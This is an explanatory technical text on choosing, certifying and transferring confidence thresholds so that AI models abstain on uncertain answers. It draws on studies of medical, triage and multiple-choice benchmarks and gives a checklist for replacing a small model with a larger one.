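Real models differ in this way. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 13 decision models, which return a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate was 1.7% for Jev and 12.8% for Solar Decide Flash. If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 10 for an error, accepting these answers would give an average penalty of 0.17 for Jev and 1.28 for Solar Decide Flash. Abstaining on all of Solar Decide Flash's answers would therefore give a lower penalty than accepting them.

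Chow's threshold applies to a single answer, whereas an error limit usually applies to the average over all accepted answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that with perfect calibration, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the error rate below 20%. That threshold can be much stricter than a 20% limit requires. If half of a calibrated model's answers have a confidence of 0.95 and half have 0.70, a threshold of 0.8 gives 50% coverage and a 5% error rate. Accepting every answer gives an error rate of 17.5%, which also meets the limit.

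Telling a language model the threshold and relying on it to abstain when its confidence is lower does not work well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) raised the threshold stated in the prompt from 0.5 to 0.9 and found that the abstention rates of eight models changed by between −0.6 and +4.8 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.75, seven of the eight models scored better when a separate program applied the threshold to their confidence scores.

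### Fitting the threshold on labelled data

An operator with labelled examples can find a good threshold without knowing any probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule only requires knowing whether the chance of being right is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the rule accepts the prediction whether that chance is 0.88 or 0.96.

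The operator can therefore try each threshold on the labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Suppose an error costs 4 and an abstention costs 1 for the ten answers used earlier. Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.75. With the model's overconfident scores, this threshold accepts A to E, for a total cost of 9 from five abstentions and one error. Trying every threshold instead gives 0.92, which accepts only A, B and C, for a total cost of 7 from seven abstentions.

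*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) cites studies in which thresholds chosen by minimizing total cost did better on real data than those given by Chow's rule.

*Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* fitted two thresholds this way on 287 of its 1,433 images. The system reports a tumour above the upper threshold, reports no tumour below the lower one, and abstains in between. The study set penalties of 2 for a missed tumour, 1 for a false alarm and 0.15 for an abstention, and tried thresholds in steps of 0.01.

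Chow's reasoning gives the thresholds for a perfectly calibrated model with these costs. The expected cost of reporting a tumour is 1 minus the probability of a tumour, so the upper threshold should be 0.85. The expected cost of reporting no tumour is twice the probability of a tumour, so the lower threshold should be 0.075. If the fitted thresholds are far from these values and the sample is large enough, the model's probabilities are miscalibrated, but the fitted thresholds still work.

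Ranking is enough to set a threshold when there are labelled examples and new cases resemble them. Calibration is useful when the harm from an error varies from case to case. Braking for a shadow is more dangerous when another car is close behind, so a self-driving car's planner needs a threshold that changes with traffic. With calibrated probabilities, the planner can calculate each threshold from how harmful each kind of error would be.

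The operator should test a fitted threshold on different examples from those used to choose it. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recommends this split for thresholds, as with recalibration. The brain-tumour study reports that there is no record of which scans were used to set its thresholds, so its improvement may be overstated.

### Checking whether the target is possible

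Before fitting a threshold, the operator should check that the model gets enough answers right. Even if the confidence score ranks answers perfectly, accuracy on the questions the model answers can't exceed its accuracy at full coverage divided by the coverage. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use this ceiling to test whether language models can help diagnose very rare diseases.

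Eight small open-weight models named the right disease first in at most 4.6% of these cases. A system that accepted only the most promising 10% of cases could therefore be at most 46% accurate on them, so no confidence score could reach a target of 50%. This limit applied even to Qwen-32B, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, was right in 18.6% of cases, or 22.4% when it reasoned first, so it could reach the target if its confidence score ranked the cases well enough.

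Labelled examples can also show which confidence score to use. Jiang and colleagues tested Exomiser, a diagnostic program that ranks genes by how well they match a patient's findings. A threshold on its top score gave no usable result. A threshold on the gap between its top two scores worked much better. It selected 10% of the very rare cases, with an accuracy of 29.0%, compared with 13.3% overall. They also prove that unlabelled scores alone can't show whether switching to the gap will help.

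### Certifying a threshold

A threshold that meets an error limit on the labelled examples may exceed it on new cases, partly because the operator chose the threshold that looked best. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that allows for this. Stated for confidence scores, it has five steps:

1. Set aside labelled examples that played no part in training the model.
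2. List *K* candidate thresholds before looking at which answers are right.
3. At each candidate, count the accepted answers, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at each candidate. For an overall confidence level of 95%, allow each bound a failure probability of 0.05/*K*.
5. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If there is none, the system should not answer alone at all.

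The division by *K* corrects for trying many thresholds. Twenty bounds that each fail 5% of the time could together fail up to 100% of the time. If each fails only 0.25% of the time, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%. (The algorithm printed in the paper leaves out this division, although the proof depends on it.)

Step 4 usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the error rate at which the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors in *n* answers equals the allowed failure probability. With no errors, the bound is 1 minus the *n*th root of the allowed failure probability. The table shows how many accepted answers are needed if none of them is wrong.

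| Error limit | One threshold chosen in advance | Best of 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 27 |
| 10% | 29 | 57 |
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |

Dong and Shinnou also allow the simpler Hoeffding bound, which is the observed error rate *k*/*n* plus a margin that depends only on *n* and the allowed failure probability. It is much looser than the Clopper–Pearson bound when errors are rare. With 20 candidates and no errors in 57 answers, the Hoeffding bound is 23% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 10%.

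Shen applied the Clopper–Pearson procedure to the stated confidence of eleven small language models, using 200 labelled questions from each of two tests. Three of the 22 combinations of model and test received a certified threshold at an error limit of 20%, and none did at 10%.

| Certified at 20% | Coverage on new questions | Error rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
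| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The first two certificates mostly reflect accuracy, since the models answered almost everything. Abstention made a large difference only on TruthfulQA, where it reduced the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%.

In the first row, Qwen2.5-14B's error rate on new questions was below 10%, but 200 questions were too few to certify that. With 20 candidate thresholds, a system that accepts all 200 answers can make at most 8 errors and still be certified at a 10% limit, or 24 at a 20% limit. If its true error rate were 8.1%, it would need roughly 2,000 accepted answers for an even chance of being certified at the 10% limit.

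Chance also affects which models pass. Gemma 3 12B was slightly more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on ARC but received no certificate. At its error rate of 10.8%, it should make about 22 errors in 200 answers, close to the maximum of 24 allowed, so it could fail on an unlucky set of questions.

An operator can use the same labelled examples for Platt scaling and for the certificate, because a strictly increasing adjustment doesn't change which sets of answers the thresholds can accept. Shen's proof does not cover isotonic scaling, which uses the labels to decide which scores to merge.

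The certificate covers the average error rate on cases like the labelled ones, not the error rate within each group, and it no longer holds if the cases change.

### Target calibration error

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, propose a metric for whether a system keeps to the error rate that its operator asked for. For each target error rate *α*, they choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while meeting the target on one set of examples. They then measure the error rate *R*(*α*) on another set. Target calibration error (TCE) is the average difference:

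TCE = average of |*R*(*α*) − *α*| over the chosen targets.

If the target error rates are 10% and 20% and the measured rates are 16% and 21%, TCE is 3.5 percentage points. Unlike ECE, TCE works for scores that are not probabilities, such as entropy, because it only compares the error rates at the fitted thresholds with their targets.

One study tested four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general and medical questions, with target error rates from 5% to 30%. Scores based on entropy often failed to meet the lower targets. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, these scores couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% unless the model answered almost nothing, and thresholds fitted to low targets gave error rates well above them. Some wrong answers had very low entropy, so no threshold could exclude them without also excluding most of the right ones.

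Adding a probe of the model's internal state usually improved both TCE and excess AURC. The main exception was the hardest set of medical questions, where combining the probe with entropy over groups of similar answers did not reliably lower TCE.

An average over targets from 5% to 30% can hide a failure at the one target a hospital needs. TCE also counts an error rate below the target as a miss, although the only harm is lower coverage. If a system declines every question, Phillips and colleagues use its error rate at full coverage. A model that would be wrong on 30% of questions if it answered them all, but declines them all at a 5% target, therefore counts as missing by 25 points, although it gave no wrong answers. It is best to report the error rate and coverage at each target alongside TCE.

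### Moving a threshold to other questions or inputs

A threshold that works on one task can fail badly on another. Shen took thresholds fitted to a 20% error limit on ARC and used them on TruthfulQA, which is harder for these models.

| Model | Coverage | Error rate | Coverage, recalibrated | Error rate, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
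| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | none |

All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Four of them still answered nearly every question, so their error rates were close to their ordinary error rates on TruthfulQA. The models were accurate enough on ARC that the thresholds accepted almost every answer there, and the thresholds stayed the same on the harder test.

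The last two columns show the results when Shen fitted a separate temperature for each task. This nearly fixed the problem for Gemma 3 12B but made no difference for Llama 3.1 8B, whose confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Terven and colleagues found a similar failure with Qwen3-14B. For a chosen confidence threshold *τ*, a right answer earned 1 − *τ* points, a wrong answer lost *τ* points and an abstention earned zero, so answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above *τ*. They calibrated two confidence scores on TriviaQA and applied them unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. With either score, the system averaged less than zero points, which is worse than never answering.

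A threshold of 0.65 should have kept errors to at most 35% of accepted answers. On NQ-Open, 63% of accepted answers were wrong when the model assessed its own answers, and 46% were wrong when a selector trained to predict mistakes assessed them. The selector also ranked answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648, but this did not make 0.65 the right threshold. The automatic grader had marked some correct answers as wrong. Correcting a sample of these brought the selector's average score close to zero, though still not clearly above it.

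Their results also show that a threshold can leave too few answers to compare. Only two of the 2,000 TriviaQA answers passed a threshold of 0.85 on the model's own assessment. Both were right, but a selective risk of 0% based on two answers is not a useful measure of the system.

At the same confidence threshold, a model can have different error rates on different medical questions. When Jev gave a probability above 0.90, it was wrong 1.7% of the time in the study of 13 decision models, but between 12% and 14% of the time in *Jev in Medicine* (2026) on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers. GPT-6 Sol's error rate on PubMedQA was in the same range. Both models were overconfident on average on every set of questions tested for calibration.

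A change in the inputs can do similar damage. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* classified images of the digestive tract. With a random split into training and test images, the 25% of answers with the highest confidence were all correct. When the test images had a different resolution, accuracy at the same coverage was 85.2%. The confidence ranking was still useful, since accuracy on all the images was only 68.3%, but an accuracy estimate based on the first test would have been almost 15 percentage points too high.

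### Moving a threshold to a new model

An operator who switches to a new model also needs a new threshold, even if the new model is better. When Jev and Solar Decide Flash answered the same medical questions, the same threshold led to very different risks for the two models.

Further training can make a new threshold necessary even when the model's size stays the same. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compared models before and after preference training in four training recipes. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely changed. After temperature scaling, neither calibration error nor AUROC differed much between the models before and after preference training. The preference-trained models could therefore abstain about as well as the earlier ones, but only with a new threshold.

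The new model will also get some questions wrong that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a way to predict these new mistakes in six model updates. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities the old and new models gave an answer worked better. No single signal worked everywhere, so an operator can't rely on the new model's confidence to reveal all its new mistakes.

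### Averages that hide weak groups

A system can meet its error limit on average while failing the patients who most need help. When the endoscopy system accepted only the most confident 25% of images at the changed resolution, it recognized 98.5% of the normal ones but only 61.1% of the abnormal ones. It had gained accuracy mainly by picking out normal images.

Some errors also do more harm than others. *ELICITED* (2026) tested language models on triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care. Most models were at least as confident when they badly underestimated the urgency as when they were right. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in such cases, so abstaining at low confidence may catch some of their worst errors. For the other models, a low overall error rate would not show that dangerous mistakes were going to a reviewer.

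*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) studied models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. The best-known of these models, MedFuse, combines health records with chest X-rays. Its ECE averaged only 2.1% over the conditions. Its AUROC for telling patients with a condition from those without it averaged 0.739 over all patients, and 0.705 over different thresholds for declining uncertain cases. Abstaining therefore lowered the AUROC slightly on average, though results varied widely between conditions.

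They blame severe miscalibration on rare conditions. Among patients who had the condition, MedFuse's calibration error averaged 49%. But this measure is misleading because it includes only patients who had the outcome being predicted. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and a model gives every patient a 10% chance of having it. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its error among the patients who have the condition is 90 percentage points. The fall in AUROC is better evidence that abstaining failed.

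Average ECE did not reflect that failure. When Lechuga López and colleagues gave more weight to rare conditions in training, AUROC with abstention rose to 0.764, but average ECE more than doubled to 4.9%. A hospital that used ECE to choose between the two versions would have picked the one that was worse at abstaining.

### Replacing a small model with a larger one

*Chinese Decision* (2026) is a good test case for replacing a model because it compares models of three sizes trained on the same data. The models answer multiple-choice questions in Chinese on general, medical, legal and financial subjects and return a probability for each option.

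| | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy at 80% coverage | 92.5% | 93.2% | 94.7% |
| AURC | 3.40% | 3.08% | 2.52% |
| Excess AURC | 1.89% | 1.75% | 1.48% |
| Brier score (all options) | 0.224 | 0.213 | 0.191 |
| ECE | 0.27% | 0.64% | 1.00% |

The smallest model has the lowest ECE, even after temperature scaling, but the largest does best on every other metric. Its higher ECE doesn't matter for a system that abstains. Its lower Brier score suggests that its probabilities better distinguish likely answers from unlikely ones, which may matter more to a planner than an average calibration error of one percentage point.

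The paper concludes from the fall in excess AURC that the larger models rank their errors better. However, excess AURC also depends on accuracy. Dividing it by the excess AURC of an uninformative score at the same accuracy gives 0.123, 0.120 and 0.114, from the smallest model to the largest. By this measure, the ranking improved with size by only about 7%, while excess AURC fell by 22%.

The averages also hide losses. Moving from 2 billion to 4 billion parameters corrected 14,317 wrong answers but made 8,640 correct ones wrong. Of the 55 larger question sources, 30 improved clearly and one got clearly worse. On that source, a product catalogue, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 64.6%, and the larger model's ECE was 22.6%. A shop that used the model only for its catalogue would have been better off keeping the smaller one.

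Calibration errors can also cancel between subjects. At its fitted temperature, the smallest model was overconfident on general questions and underconfident on medical and financial ones. Its ECE was above 1% in each of the four subjects but below 0.3% overall. *Chinese Decision* recommends fitting a separate temperature for each subject if each question's subject is known.

An operator who is considering a larger model can proceed as follows:

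1. Write down what happens to accepted and declined cases, including how often reviewers are wrong. Choose the main metric from the table of settings.
2. Collect recent labelled cases from the actual deployment, with enough from every group in which errors would be serious. Use some of them for fitting and keep the rest for testing.
3. Run both models on the same cases with the same kind of confidence score. Rule out any model whose accuracy is too low to reach the target at the required coverage.
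4. Fit a new threshold for each model. If the error limit is strict, certify it, and count every candidate threshold and every model tried in the correction. If a planner or a person will use the probabilities, recalibrate both models as well.
5. Compare the models on the test cases by the metric chosen in step 1. For probabilities, prefer the lower Brier score, provided that the calibration error is acceptable.
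6. Repeat the comparison for each important group, and read the answers that the smaller model got right and the larger one gets wrong. Keep the smaller model for any group in which the larger one is worse, or send that group to reviewers.
7. Make the system abstain on any kind of case for which nobody has fitted a threshold, as *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* does.
8. After the change, have people check a random sample of accepted answers. Reviewers who see only declined cases will never notice that the error rate among accepted ones has risen. Fit the threshold again whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of case changes.
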